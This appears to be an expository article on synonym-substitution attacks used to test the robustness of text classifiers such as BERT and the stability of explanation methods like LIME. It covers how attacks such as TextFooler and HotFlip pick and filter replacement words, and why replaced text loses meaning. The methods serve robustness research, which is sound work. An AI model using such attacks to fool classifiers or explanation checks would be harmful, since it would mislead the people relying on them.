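# Meaning-preserving word substitution in robustness tests: coverage and readability

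## What a stability test requires of the altered text

Word substitution is a method of testing computer models that process text. A program replaces some words with near-synonyms, runs the model on the original and altered texts, and compares the two outputs. Researchers use the method to test text classifiers, which assign a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a text, and methods that explain what a classifier did. An explanation here is a list of the text's words ranked by their weight in one prediction. The target model is the classifier being tested or, in tests of explanations, the classifier whose prediction is being explained.

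In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues took a line from a collection of film reviews, "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", and replaced "fine" with "refined". The target model labelled both versions positive, but the explanation method under test, which scores words by the gradient of the model's loss, ranked the words differently. A person would see the same verdict in both sentences, for the same reasons. If the model's label also stays the same but the explanation changes, the tester has a reason to distrust the explanation.

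### The conditional behind the test

Stability is a conditional property: if the input changes insignificantly, the output should change insignificantly too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, put this into mathematical form for explanations. Write $e(x)$ for the explanation of an input $x$. The method is stable around $x$ if, for a modest constant $L$,

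$$\|e(x)-e(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every $x'$ within a small distance of $x$. They estimated $L$ by searching the neighbourhood of $x$ for the largest ratio of explanation change to input change. A large $L$ means that a small edit can move the explanation a long way.

The denominator of that ratio, the distance between the two inputs, is hard to measure for text. Images and tables consist of numbers, so the distance between two inputs is easy to compute. There is no agreed distance between "fine" and "refined", and Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, give this as a reason why work on text lagged behind. A substitution test therefore measures how much the output changed, and has to ensure that the input hardly changed by setting separate conditions on the altered text.

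When those conditions fail, the first half of the conditional is false, so a changed output is not evidence of instability. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019), which introduced the popular attack TextFooler, gives an example in its error analysis. The target model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running. If "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the second sentence, that sentence no longer follows, so a model is right to change its answer.

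Word substitutions can also change a text's meaning in tests of explanations. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, tested explanations of a classifier that matches symptoms to diagnoses. One patient reports a rash on the back, elbows and knees. A search replaced "knees" with "hips", which reduced the similarity between the old and new explanations to 42.9%, below the 50% threshold for success. The edit satisfied all the constraints of the search, but it changed the location of the rash, so a sound explanation method might well have to produce a different explanation. A second search on the same text replaced "covered" with "encompassed" and reduced the similarity to 48.9%. This smaller drop is better evidence of instability because the substitution stays closer to the original meaning.

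A text can also lose its original meaning gradually. Yang and colleagues asked four postgraduates to score how well altered texts kept the original meaning, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). In one condition, which used short film reviews and targeted the 2018 language model BERT, the average score was 2.75 after one replacement and 2.23 after three. Yang and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the meaning survived. This interpretation is reasonable for one replacement but generous for three, and they themselves advise testers to limit the number of edits.

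Even when a substitution preserves meaning perfectly, the model may treat the two texts differently, and a correct explanation should then differ too. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split separates an input with the value 2.99 from one with 3.01. The inputs are almost identical, but the tree probably uses different features for each. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that, for several explanation methods, the smoothness of the target model sets a lower bound on how robust its explanations are. So a changed explanation is evidence about the explanation method and the target model together. For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether the change is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model may want the explanation to reflect every quirk,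 while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation at least as stable as the model.

### Where each kind of test ends

To test a classifier's robustness, the tester searches for an altered text $d'$ that keeps the meaning of the original $d$ but gets a different label from the target model $f$, so that $f(d') \neq f(d)$. The search stops as soon as the label changes.

A stability test of an explanation must keep the label, because a text that moves to another class should get a different explanation. The tester therefore needs $f(d') = f(d)$ together with a different explanation, $e' \neq e$. The second requirement is vague because almost any edit shifts some weight a little. Burger and Walter acknowledge that deciding how much difference is enough is a matter of judgement. Earlier tests avoided this decision by running until they had used up either the candidate words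 or a fixed number of replacements.

Later work counts an explanation as changed when its similarity to the original explanation falls below a success threshold. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds of 60, 50, 40 and 30%. On one patient's description of headaches, the search made one replacement to reach 60%, two for 50%, four for 40% and seven for 30%. Neither the text nor the model determines which threshold is right.

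### LIME in three steps

Much of the evidence on text concerns LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

1. LIME picks words of the text at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It does this $n$ times, which gives $n$ shortened copies.
2. It runs the target model on each copy and records the probability of the label it is explaining.
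3. It fits a simple linear model that predicts those probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The fitted weights, in order of size, are the explanation.

In the third step, copies close to the original count for more. If $z_i$ is a shortened copy, $z_i'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which words it still has, and $\pi(z_i)$ its closeness to the original, LIME chooses the word weights $w$ that minimise

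$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-w\cdot z_i'\bigr)^2$$

while limiting the number of words in the list. These deletions are internal to LIME. The stability test replaces words beforehand, and then runs the whole of LIME again on the altered text.

LIME works with any classifier and is faster than an exact computation of SHAP, a rival method. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) credits these advantages for LIME's continued popularity despite its known instability across repeated runs. In the original paper, however, Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to sampling noise. In 2023 Burger and colleagues kept the texts and models fixed and varied only $n$, the number of samples LIME draws, between 1,000 and 7,000. The average similarity to the explanation at the default of 5,000 was 82.0% on tweets, 84.0% on symptom descriptions and 71.5% on film reviews.

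*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) reports that LIME is relatively stable, because a simulation found the linear system in its third step to be well conditioned (small errors in the input produce small errors in the output). Yang and colleagues also ranked LIME as the most stable of five methods. These findings are probably compatible with the evidence of instability, because a well-conditioned fit can still vary with the random copies it receives, and the most stable of five methods can still be unstable. Testers therefore need a baseline measured on unedited text. On film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, a measure of rank change among the top five words was 4.92 with no edit and 10.43 after the substitutions of Burger and colleagues. Only the excess over 4.92 can count against LIME's handling of the edits.

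### The conditions of a valid explanation test

The 2023 paper by Burger and colleagues states the test as an optimisation problem, and the 2025 work keeps its main conditions. The tester looks for the altered text $d'$ that makes the similarity between the explanations $e$ and $e'$ as low as possible, subject to four constraints:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The target model makes the same prediction | $f(d') = f(d)$ |
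| Sentence similarity is at least $\delta$ | $\mathrm{Sim}_s(d,d') \ge \delta$ |
| The number of replacements $r$ is at most a share $\epsilon$ of the text length | $r \le \epsilon\,\lvert d\rvert$ |
| The top $k$ words of the original explanation are still present in the new one | $e_{1..k} \subseteq e'$ |

The first condition can be checked exactly with one run of the model. The second can only be checked approximately, and Burger and Walter usually apply it only after the search, because checking it at every step takes too much computing time. The third condition, the budget, is needed because the second misses some changes. As replacements accumulate, a text loses context in ways that people notice but an automatic score does not capture.

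The fourth condition is that the highest-ranked words stay in the text. LIME's explanation can only list words that are in the text, so swapping a top word for a synonym changes the list even if LIME works perfectly. How much this matters depends on how one compares the lists. Burger and colleagues (2025) first used the Jaccard index, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in both. At the 60% threshold, every attack on a set of tweets succeeded by this measure, but 5% did when they gave partial credit for synonyms. Yang and colleagues replace the most influential words first, so some of the change they measured may come from the replacements themselves.

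Protected words may still fall in rank, which is the change the test is meant to detect. In an example from the 2023 paper, a patient mentions a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" seems not to change the complaint. It left the prediction the same but moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

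### The four-step substitution loop

Most methods look for $d'$ with the same loop: rank the words, propose candidates, filter them, accept one. TextFooler is the usual model.

TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by how much the target model's confidence drops when each one is deleted. It skips stop words such as "the". Starting with the top-ranked word, it proposes up to 50 replacements, the word's nearest neighbours in a word embedding (a table that gives each word a vector, here adjusted so that synonyms lie close together). It then removes candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the whole sentence too dissimilar to the original. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler accepts whichever of them keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it accepts the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, if any does, and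 goes on to the next word.

An explanation test needs few changes to this procedure. Burger and colleagues skip the protected words when ranking, and accept the candidate that most reduces the similarity between explanations without changing the label. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper behind an open library of text attacks, describes each attack as a combination of a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method. The library's code for TextFooler lists the part-of-speech check and the sentence encoder as separate components, so a tester can easily replace the goal function and keep the rest, including the weaknesses of the candidate words.

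Searching for word substitutions takes computing time. TextFooler needed on average 166 queries to BERT for a 20-word review and 1,134 for a 215-word one. In an explanation test, each candidate requires a complete run of LIME, so a single word takes thousands of queries. Burger and colleagues estimated that a full set of experiments on long film reviews would take about 125 days on one graphics processor, and left those reviews out. Much of the 2025 evidence therefore comes from texts that average 11 or 29 words.

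### Coverage, sentence similarity and perplexity

Coverage is the share of a text's words that the test has replaced. Papers usually call it the perturbation rate:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{r}{\lvert d\rvert}$$

The soccer sentence has 11 words, so replacing "fine" gives a coverage of 1/11, or 9.1%. The 2023 paper by Burger and colleagues counts distinct words instead. Since "its" occurs twice, the same edit would give 10%. The gap widens in long texts, which repeat more words.

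Sentence similarity is the cosine between the vectors $u$ and $v$ that an encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, assigns to the original and the altered text:

$$\mathrm{Sim}_s(d,d') = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A sentence similarity of 1 means that the vectors for the original and altered texts point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues found the score more stable for texts of more than 10 words, which is a problem for tests on tweets, since these can be shorter. Their 2019 attack on BERT cut its accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack replaced an average of 16.7% of the words, and the average sentence similarity was 0.65.

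Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1,\dots,t_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

where $p$ is the probability the language model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower values suggest more natural wording. Burger and colleagues computed it in 2023 with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. With DistilBERT as the target, their substitutions raised the average from 12.3 to 47.5 on symptom descriptions, from 33.2 to 67.0 on film reviews and from 167 to 359 on tweets. Sentence similarity was 0.88 or 0.89 in all three cases, so by that score alone the damage looks equal, while perplexity almost quadrupled on the symptom descriptions and roughly doubled on the others. The untouched tweets also scored far worse than the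 altered symptom descriptions. A perplexity figure is therefore of use only next to the figure for the original text.

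## Why readability falls as more words are replaced

Every replacement risks introducing a wrong meaning, a grammatical error or an odd phrase, and these risks add up over a text. Later replacements may also be worse than earlier ones, because the search has already replaced many of the words that have good synonyms and some of the words that made clear what a sentence was about.

### How small errors add up

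Suppose that a substitution is acceptable with probability $p$, whatever happens to the other words. A text with $r$ replacements then contains no bad substitution with probability

$$P(\text{clean}) = p^{\,r}$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.9, 73% of 30-word texts are clean after 3 replacements (10% coverage) and 15% are clean after 18 (60% coverage).

The 0.9 is an invented figure, and probably a generous one. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of 100 texts before and after a synonym substitution, and their judgement stayed the same for 85% of them. For versions of the texts that an attack had already altered, the share was 71%. Keeping the same sentiment is a lower bar than keeping the meaning. On the other hand, annotators may waver over an untouched text too, which would lower both figures. Used as values of $p$, they give:

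| Chance that one substitution is acceptable | 1 replacement | 3 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (illustration) | 90% | 73% | 39% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 61% | 23% | 5% |
| 0.71 | 71% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |

Chiang and Lee (2022) report in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that TextFooler replaces about 9 words in an average news item of 38.6 words, a coverage of 23%.

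Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of calculation from real ratings in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked people to rate individual substitutions from four attacks on BERT, then combined the ratings with a probabilistic analysis of whole texts. Between 96% and 99% of the attacks failed to preserve meaning. The remaining 1% to 4% is close to the 5% in the table's bottom row, although the two studies used different criteria.

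The formula depends on the number of replacements, not their share of the text. A 230-word film review at 10% coverage has 23 replacements and, with $p$ at 0.9, a 9% chance of being clean. A budget set as a fixed share of length therefore lets more errors into long texts. Similarly, Burger and colleagues noticed in 2023 that altered texts, especially longer ones, became appreciably less consistent once coverage passed about 20%.

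Real substitutions are not independent. If the bad ones cluster in a few difficult texts, more texts stay clean than the formula predicts. If each replacement makes the next one more likely to be bad, fewer texts stay clean than predicted.

### Lost context and scarce synonyms

Many words have several senses, and readers use the surrounding words to pick the right one. Chiang and Lee give the example of a film review that contains the sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" as a synonym in the sense of pushing for something. A reader who sees "I highly urge it" can probably still guess what the reviewer meant from "highly" and the rest of the review. If the search replaces those words as well, the reader has less context to guess from.

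The annotators' judgements in *Double Perturbation* fit this account. A substitution changed the judged sentiment in 15% of the original texts and in 29% of the texts that already contained other changes. Selection may explain part of the gap, because the altered texts all came from successful attacks, and an attack may succeed precisely where a substitution changes the meaning.

Good candidates are also rare. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in a collection of news items and examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each in the word embedding that TextFooler uses. On average, the 30 candidates included:

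| Kind of candidate | Average number among 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend" | 1.55 |
| Anything else | 27.22 |

An average of 0.22 means that at most 22% of these words can have a right-sense synonym on their list. A search that replaces a larger share of such words has to use some replacements that are not right-sense synonyms. BERT's candidates included even fewer right-sense synonyms, averaging 0.08 per word when the model filled a blank and 0.14 when it was given the original word.

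Attacks that take candidates directly from WordNet still have this problem if they ignore which sense of the word is meant. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by such an attack. Only 20.2% had the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms of the word in some other sense.

These counts are probably too strict. The software that identified the sense of each original word makes mistakes. WordNet also omits many near-synonyms, so some of the 27 unclassified candidates, which Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate, would be usable. But even if the true number of good candidates were twice as large, more than half of the words would have none.

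The search further reduces readability because, in an explanation test, it accepts the candidate word that changes the explanation most, even if another would read better.

### The headaches text, replacement by replacement

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) prints every altered version of the headaches description that needed seven replacements to reach the 30% threshold. The original has 48 words, counting "over-the-counter" as one. The greedy search replaced one word at a time and kept whichever replacement helped most at that step.

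| Success threshold | Replacements | Coverage | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 2.1% | pain → agony |
| 50% | 2 | 4.2% | pain → agony, help → assistance |
| 40% | 4 | 8.3% | pain → agony, help → aiding, seem → appears, tried → strived |
| 30% | 7 | 14.6% | the four above, and having → assuming, side → sides, have → ai |

After one replacement, the patient takes "agony relievers". The phrase is odd, but "over-the-counter" and "help" make its meaning clear. The second replacement puts a noun where the sentence needs a verb, so the relievers "don't seem to assistance much". After four replacements, the patient has "strived taking" relievers that "don't appears to aiding much". All four changes are in the same sentence, and a reader has to reconstruct it from the few content words that remain.

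The last three replacements affect "having", "side" and "have", common words with few or no exact synonyms. The patient has now been "assuming headaches". "Have" has become "ai", a form of the French verb for "have", which is probably why it is a neighbour of the English word. At just under 15% coverage, the text reads like a poor machine translation.

Burger and Walter, who reprint the seven-replacement version, say that none of its replacements is particularly good and that the best remedy is to make fewer. So 0.9 is far too high a value of $p$ for this text. The errors began with the first or second replacement, and further replacements added to them.

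All this damage changed the explanation only modestly. In the original, "headaches" has a weight of 2.80 and the next word, "sensitivity", has 0.30. After seven replacements they are still first and second, so a doctor who looked only at the top two words would see no difference. Lower down, "vomiting" has dropped from sixth place to eighteenth, and "tried", which was fourth, has been replaced by "strived", which is third. Burger and Walter give the similarity of the two explanations as 22.1%, using a measure that compares word ranks and gives more influence to words with larger weights.

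### Text quality by threshold

Averages show the same trend, so it is not limited to one badly altered text. The following figures from Burger and colleagues (2024) are for symptom descriptions, with DistilBERT as the target model and the Jaccard index used to measure similarity between explanations.

| Success threshold | Share of texts that reached it | Coverage | Sentence similarity | "PPL" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
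| 60% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.17 | 0.86 | 3.03 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 4.02 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 6.35 |

The averages include only the texts that reached the threshold, so the rows do not compare the same texts. Each batch had 50 texts, so the last row describes only three. The direction of the trend is still credible because it recurs elsewhere. On tweets, "PPL" rose from 1.60 to 5.06 as coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.25. When the search used Kendall's tau, a measure so sensitive that almost any edit counts as a success, symptom descriptions reached the 60% threshold with coverage of 0.04 and "PPL" of 0.30.

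A value of 0.30 cannot be a raw perplexity. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the lowest possible perplexity is 1, and the untouched symptom descriptions averaged 12.3 in the 2023 paper. The column most likely gives the relative increase over the original text:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(d')-\mathrm{PPL}(d)}{\mathrm{PPL}(d)}$$

On this reading, 0.30 means that perplexity rose by 30%, 1.98 that it roughly tripled, and 6.35 that it became more than seven times as high. Other readings fit less well. If the column were the ratio of new to old perplexity, texts with a value of 0.30 would have become much more predictable after the substitutions. If it were a difference of logarithms, 6.35 would mean a perplexity more than 500 times as high.

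If "PPL" is read as a relative increase, dividing $\ln(1+\text{"PPL"})$ by coverage gives nearly constant values for the four rows: 8.4, 8.2, 8.1 and 8.7. Perplexity is the exponential of an average over tokens, so its logarithm should rise in proportion to coverage if every replaced word adds the same amount of surprise. In a text of 29 words, the average length in this collection, each replacement would then multiply perplexity by about 1.3. These figures support the idea that errors accumulate, with little sign that later replacements are worse than earlier ones, although perplexity may not capture the loss of context that a reader notices.

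Sentence similarity fell by only 0.05 over the same range. Chiang and Lee found that the average score stayed above roughly 0.80 even after they replaced up to ten words in news items with random common words, so a text can score 0.83 and still be badly damaged.

### Perplexity in the 2023 experiments

The raw perplexities that Burger and colleagues published in 2023 allow a comparison between ways of altering the same texts. These are the averages with DistilBERT as the target model:

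| Version of the text | Film reviews | Symptom descriptions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.2 | 12.3 | 167 |
| Search guided by the explanation's centre of weight | 40.4 | 19.6 | 323 |
| Main search | 67.0 | 47.5 | 359 |
| Random words, random neighbours | 71.1 | 77.7 | 618 |

The main search raised perplexity by similar amounts with the other two target models. On symptom descriptions, perplexity rose to 4.0 times the original with BERT and 3.2 times with RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, compared with 3.9 times with DistilBERT. The search in the second row, which tracks where the weight in an explanation is centred, often reached its goal after few replacements and left the film reviews and symptom descriptions much closer to normal English. But on film reviews it moved the top words less than LIME's own random variation did, so it revealed no instability there.

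The coverage behind these numbers is uncertain. The main text of the paper sets the budget at 10% of the words, with a minimum allowance of three, which is 27% of an 11-word tweet. The appendix gives the maximum as 20%. If each replacement in a symptom description raised perplexity as much as in the 2024 figures, a near-quadrupling would correspond to a coverage of about 16%. That fits the appendix better than the main text, so it would be a mistake to cite the results as the effect of a 10% budget.

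### Replacing up to half of a text

The LIME experiments rarely replace more than a quarter of the words. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested higher coverage in *How Perturbations Propagate*, a study of language models. They took 300 passages from a standard collection of Wikipedia text and replaced 5%, 30% or 50% of the words with WordNet synonyms. They also made versions with random words for comparison. They measured how well GPT-2 predicted the text, using the average negative log-likelihood per token (the logarithm of perplexity), and how far the model's output differed from its output for the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

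| Nominal coverage | Log-likelihood loss, synonyms | Loss, random words | Output difference, synonyms | Output difference, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.21 | 4.67 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 5.43 | 7.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 6.07 | 8.56 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Synonyms raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected it is, by a factor of 1.3 at 5% coverage, 4.5 at 30% and 8.6 at 50%. They did less damage than random words at every level, but their relative advantage shrank slightly. A synonym added 39% as much loss as a random word at 5% coverage and 46% as much at 50%. This is what one would expect if understanding a synonym depends on the words around it, because more of those words have been replaced at higher coverage.

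At 50% coverage, synonym substitution changed GPT-2's output almost as much as random-word substitution did at 30%. No people rated the altered passages, so the study measures how one model from 2019 responded, not readability.

Chan and colleagues also asked how much of an attack's effect comes from the number of edits alone. They used HotFlip, an attack that picks replacement tokens by following the gradient of the model's error and does not require synonyms. A control put random tokens in the same positions. With GPT-2 at 30% replacement, the attack raised the loss to 11.03 and the control raised it to 8.52, or 65% of the attack's increase. The output difference was 0.64 for the attack and 0.57 for the control. HotFlip did more damage than its control on all six models tested, including two Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so the choice of tokens mattered, but random replacement was enough to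 produce most of the change in the output.

A stability test needs the same kind of control, because a changed explanation may reflect the amount of editing more than any particular weakness. The 2023 experiments by Burger and colleagues included randomly edited versions that come close to such a control. On film reviews, the top words moved by a total of 4.92 places for unedited texts, 5.90 after random substitutions and 10.43 after the main search. Random editing thus accounts for only about a fifth of the search's excess over unedited texts, even though it damaged the reviews slightly more than the search did. This is good evidence that the search found something beyond the effect of bad text. On tweets, where three replacements cover over a quarter of the words, the corresponding figures were 0.53, 1.31 and 2.02, so random editing accounts for about half of the excess.

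### Two texts with two explanations

High coverage lowers the similarity of two explanations even if the explanation method is perfect. Suppose that LIME ranks every distinct word of a text, and that the test replaces a share $c$ of those words with words that are new to the text. The two lists can then share only the words that stayed, so the Jaccard index cannot exceed

$$J_{\max} = \frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

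When $c$ is one third, the limit is 50%, as Burger and colleagues also report. When $c$ is 0.6, as in the illustration with 18 of 30 words, the limit is 25%. That is below the strictest threshold in the 2024 experiments, so every explanation method would count as unstable. At the 50% threshold, the average coverage on symptom descriptions was only 0.17, but that alone would lower the index to about 71%. The median similarity was 48%, so the replaced words probably account for more than half of the drop from 100%.

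Giving credit for synonyms removes this artefact of the score. When Burger and colleagues did so in 2025, the success rate at that threshold fell from 98% to 8%. This drop somewhat exaggerates the artefact. The search stops as soon as the score falls below 50%, so a typical result is 48%, and a little credit for synonyms raises it back above the threshold.

No scoring rule can restore lost meaning, however. With 18 replacements in a 30-word text, even a generous 0.9 probability that each substitution preserves the meaning leaves an 85% chance that at least one does not, and the expected number of bad substitutions is 1.8. Requiring the target model to predict the same label does not help much. Two patients can have the same illness but different symptoms, and a sound method should then give different explanations for the same diagnosis. If most of the words in a description have changed,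 the test is comparing two such patients.

A classifier test fails for the same reason, since a new label is not an error if the text has lost its meaning. Hauser and colleagues attribute most of the success of the attacks they studied to poor input, and conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest. An unchanged output would not show that the model is robust either, because a model that gives the same answer to two texts with different meanings may be ignoring the words that matter.

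## Requiring the same part of speech

A program can remove many errors like "don't seem to assistance much" by requiring a substitute to be the same part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) as the word it replaces. This requirement is called part-of-speech agreement, and in 2025 Burger and colleagues described it as a common constraint in tests of text explanations. How many errors it removes depends on how finely it divides the parts of speech, but several of the worst substitutions in the headaches text pass every version of the check.

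### Where candidates come from

Most candidates come from a thesaurus or from word vectors.

WordNet, the main thesaurus in this field, keeps nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in separate groups. A program that looks up "help" as a verb gets verbs such as "assist" and "aid", and has to look up the noun to get "assistance". The synonyms therefore have the same part of speech as the original word, provided the program knows what that is. WordNet lists dictionary forms, so to replace "helped", the program has to look up "help" and put the synonym into the past tense.

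Word vectors cover more words and include inflected forms such as "aiding". In 2023 Burger and colleagues took candidates from an embedding called counter-fitted Paragram-SL999. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Without it, "good" and "bad" would probably be close neighbours, because they occur in similar sentences.

"Nearest" can mean the smallest angle $\theta$ between two vectors or the shortest straight line between their tips. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that the choice makes no difference if all vectors have length 1, as counter-fitted vectors usually do, because then

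$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

Both definitions then give the same neighbours in the same order.

Neither definition takes part of speech into account. "Help", "assistance" and "aiding" are related in meaning, so their vectors can be close even though the words have different grammatical roles. These embeddings also give each spelling a single vector, so a word with several uses can have neighbours from different parts of speech. "Forces" is a verb in "which forces us to confront what's possible" and a plural noun in "armed forces". TextFooler replaced the verb with "vigour", which makes sense only as a neighbour of the noun. Neighbour lists also contain other forms of the original word, and Chiang and Lee counted far more of these than synonyms with the right sense.

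### How the check works

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels every word in a text with its class. It uses the surrounding words as well as the word itself, because many English words belong to more than one class. The check has five steps:

1. Tag the original text and record the label of the word to be replaced. In "they don't seem to help much", "help" is a verb.
2. Put the candidate in its place.
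3. Tag the altered text.
4. Compare the new label at that position with the recorded one.
5. Reject the candidate if the labels differ. Otherwise, pass it to the next filter.

If $T(d,i)$ is the label of the $i$-th word of text $d$, a candidate at position $i$ passes when

$$T(d',i) = T(d,i)$$

The second round of tagging is needed because candidates can be ambiguous too. "Aid" can be a noun or a verb, and the tagger needs the sentence to identify it as a verb in "to aid much".

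Relying on context also causes errors, because a tagger tends to choose the label that suits a word's position even if the word does not fit there. In 2024 Burger and colleagues printed an altered text in which "while i play tennis" had become "while i toy tennis". "Toy" follows a pronoun and precedes a noun, so a tagger may well label it a verb. It can be a verb, as in "toy with an idea", but it cannot take "tennis" as its object. A tagger given "toy" alone would probably label it a noun, and the check would reject the substitution. However, without context, that tagger could not determine the part of speech of "aid".

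Earlier replacements can also cause tagging errors. Once the headaches text contained "I ai strived taking", the words around "strived" gave little indication of its part of speech. One remedy is to test each candidate in the original text. Informal texts are harder to tag even before any words are replaced. Morris and colleagues note that their grammar checker performed poorly on lowercase film reviews, and a tagger built for edited prose could have similar problems.

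### Coarse and fine tags

Coarse tags distinguish only the main classes, such as noun, verb and adjective, while fine tags also mark grammatical form. In the widely used Penn Treebank set, "help" after "to" is VB (base form), "helps" is VBZ (third person singular, present), "helped" is VBD or VBN (past tense or past participle) and "helping" is VBG. Singular and plural nouns are NN and NNS.

Data on actual errors suggest that this distinction matters. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts before and after alteration by TextFooler or GeneticAttack, an attack that evolves a population of altered texts. These kinds of error increased most sharply:

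| Error | Example | Count in originals | Count in altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Plural after "a" | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| "-ing" form without "are" or "were" | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |
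| Noun directly after "it" | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after words such as "can" | "we can appreciative" | 4 | 46 |

The last two rows concern a word's class. The first five mostly concern its form and account for 935 of the 1,054 errors in altered texts, or 89%. Coarse tags would probably miss most of these 935 errors, although some of the substitutions also change the word's class, as when "grates" replaced the adjective "grating".

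Fine tags also reject some usable substitutions. In one altered review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "Skip the films and buy ...". The sentence is still grammatical and negative, yet BERT's prediction changed to positive. A robustness test should find this sort of weakness, but a check with fine tags would have rejected "films" because it is plural.

Grammatical errors can matter even when the meaning survives, as it does in Morris and colleagues' example, "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" If the output changes after such an edit, the model may be reacting to the error. That is a legitimate finding about how the model handles faulty English, but it is weaker evidence about how stable the model or its explanations are on the well-formed texts that most users have in mind.

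Changing the form of a candidate is often better than rejecting it. If the program reduces "appears" and "aiding" to their dictionary forms and then gives them the same form as the original words, the patient's relievers "don't appear to aid much", which reads well. "Sides" becomes "side", the original word, so the program can discard it. This keeps synonyms and removes candidates that differ from the original only in their endings.

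### What each version catches

The substitutions below come from the 2024 examples of Burger and colleagues and from the film reviews in Morris and colleagues. The "lenient" check uses coarse tags but lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Each verdict is the result a check would give if the tagger labeled words as a careful person would.

| Original → altered | Lenient coarse tags | Strict coarse tags | Fine tags | Effect on the text |
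|---|---|---|---|---|
| i love dogs → i adore dogs | pass | pass | pass | None to speak of |
| don't seem to → don't appears to | pass | pass | reject | Breaks agreement |
| to help much → to aiding much | pass | pass | reject | Wrong verb form |
| to help much → to assistance much | pass | reject | reject | No verb |
| which forces us → which vigour we | pass | reject | reject | No verb |
| a lot of heartburn → a lots of heartburn | pass | pass | reject | Breaks agreement |
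| I vomit a lot → I puked a lot | pass | pass | reject | Grammatical, but moves to the past |
| i play tennis → i toy tennis | pass | depends on tagger | depends on tagger | Nonsense, though a reader can guess |
| pain relievers → agony relievers | pass | pass | pass | Breaks a compound |
| have tried taking → have strived taking | pass | pass | pass | Wrong construction |
| having headaches → assuming headaches | pass | pass | pass | Wrong meaning |
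| dares us to say → dares we to say | pass | pass | pass | Wrong form of pronoun |

"Pain" and "agony" are both singular nouns, so they get the same tag. But "pain relievers" acts as a single term. A good substitute would be "painkillers", which replaces two words with one. In 2025 Burger and colleagues limited their method to one word at a time, because longer replacements make it harder to preserve the syntax and are rare in tests of explanations. A tester can still use tags to find two nouns in a row, which often form a compound, and have the program leave them unchanged.

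"Strived" fails for another reason. "Try" can be followed by an "-ing" form, but "strive" needs "to" and a verb. Part-of-speech tags do not record which constructions a verb allows. The Penn Treebank tagset also has one label for both "us" and "we", so even fine-grained tags cannot prevent a substitution that produces "dares we to say".

### Verbs replaced by nouns

Burger and colleagues' 2023 procedure accepts only substitutes with the same part of speech as the original word, and their 2024 work uses the same procedure. The verb "help" should therefore not have been replaced with "assistance", which is only a noun. Either the tagger made a mistake or the check allowed a noun to replace a verb.

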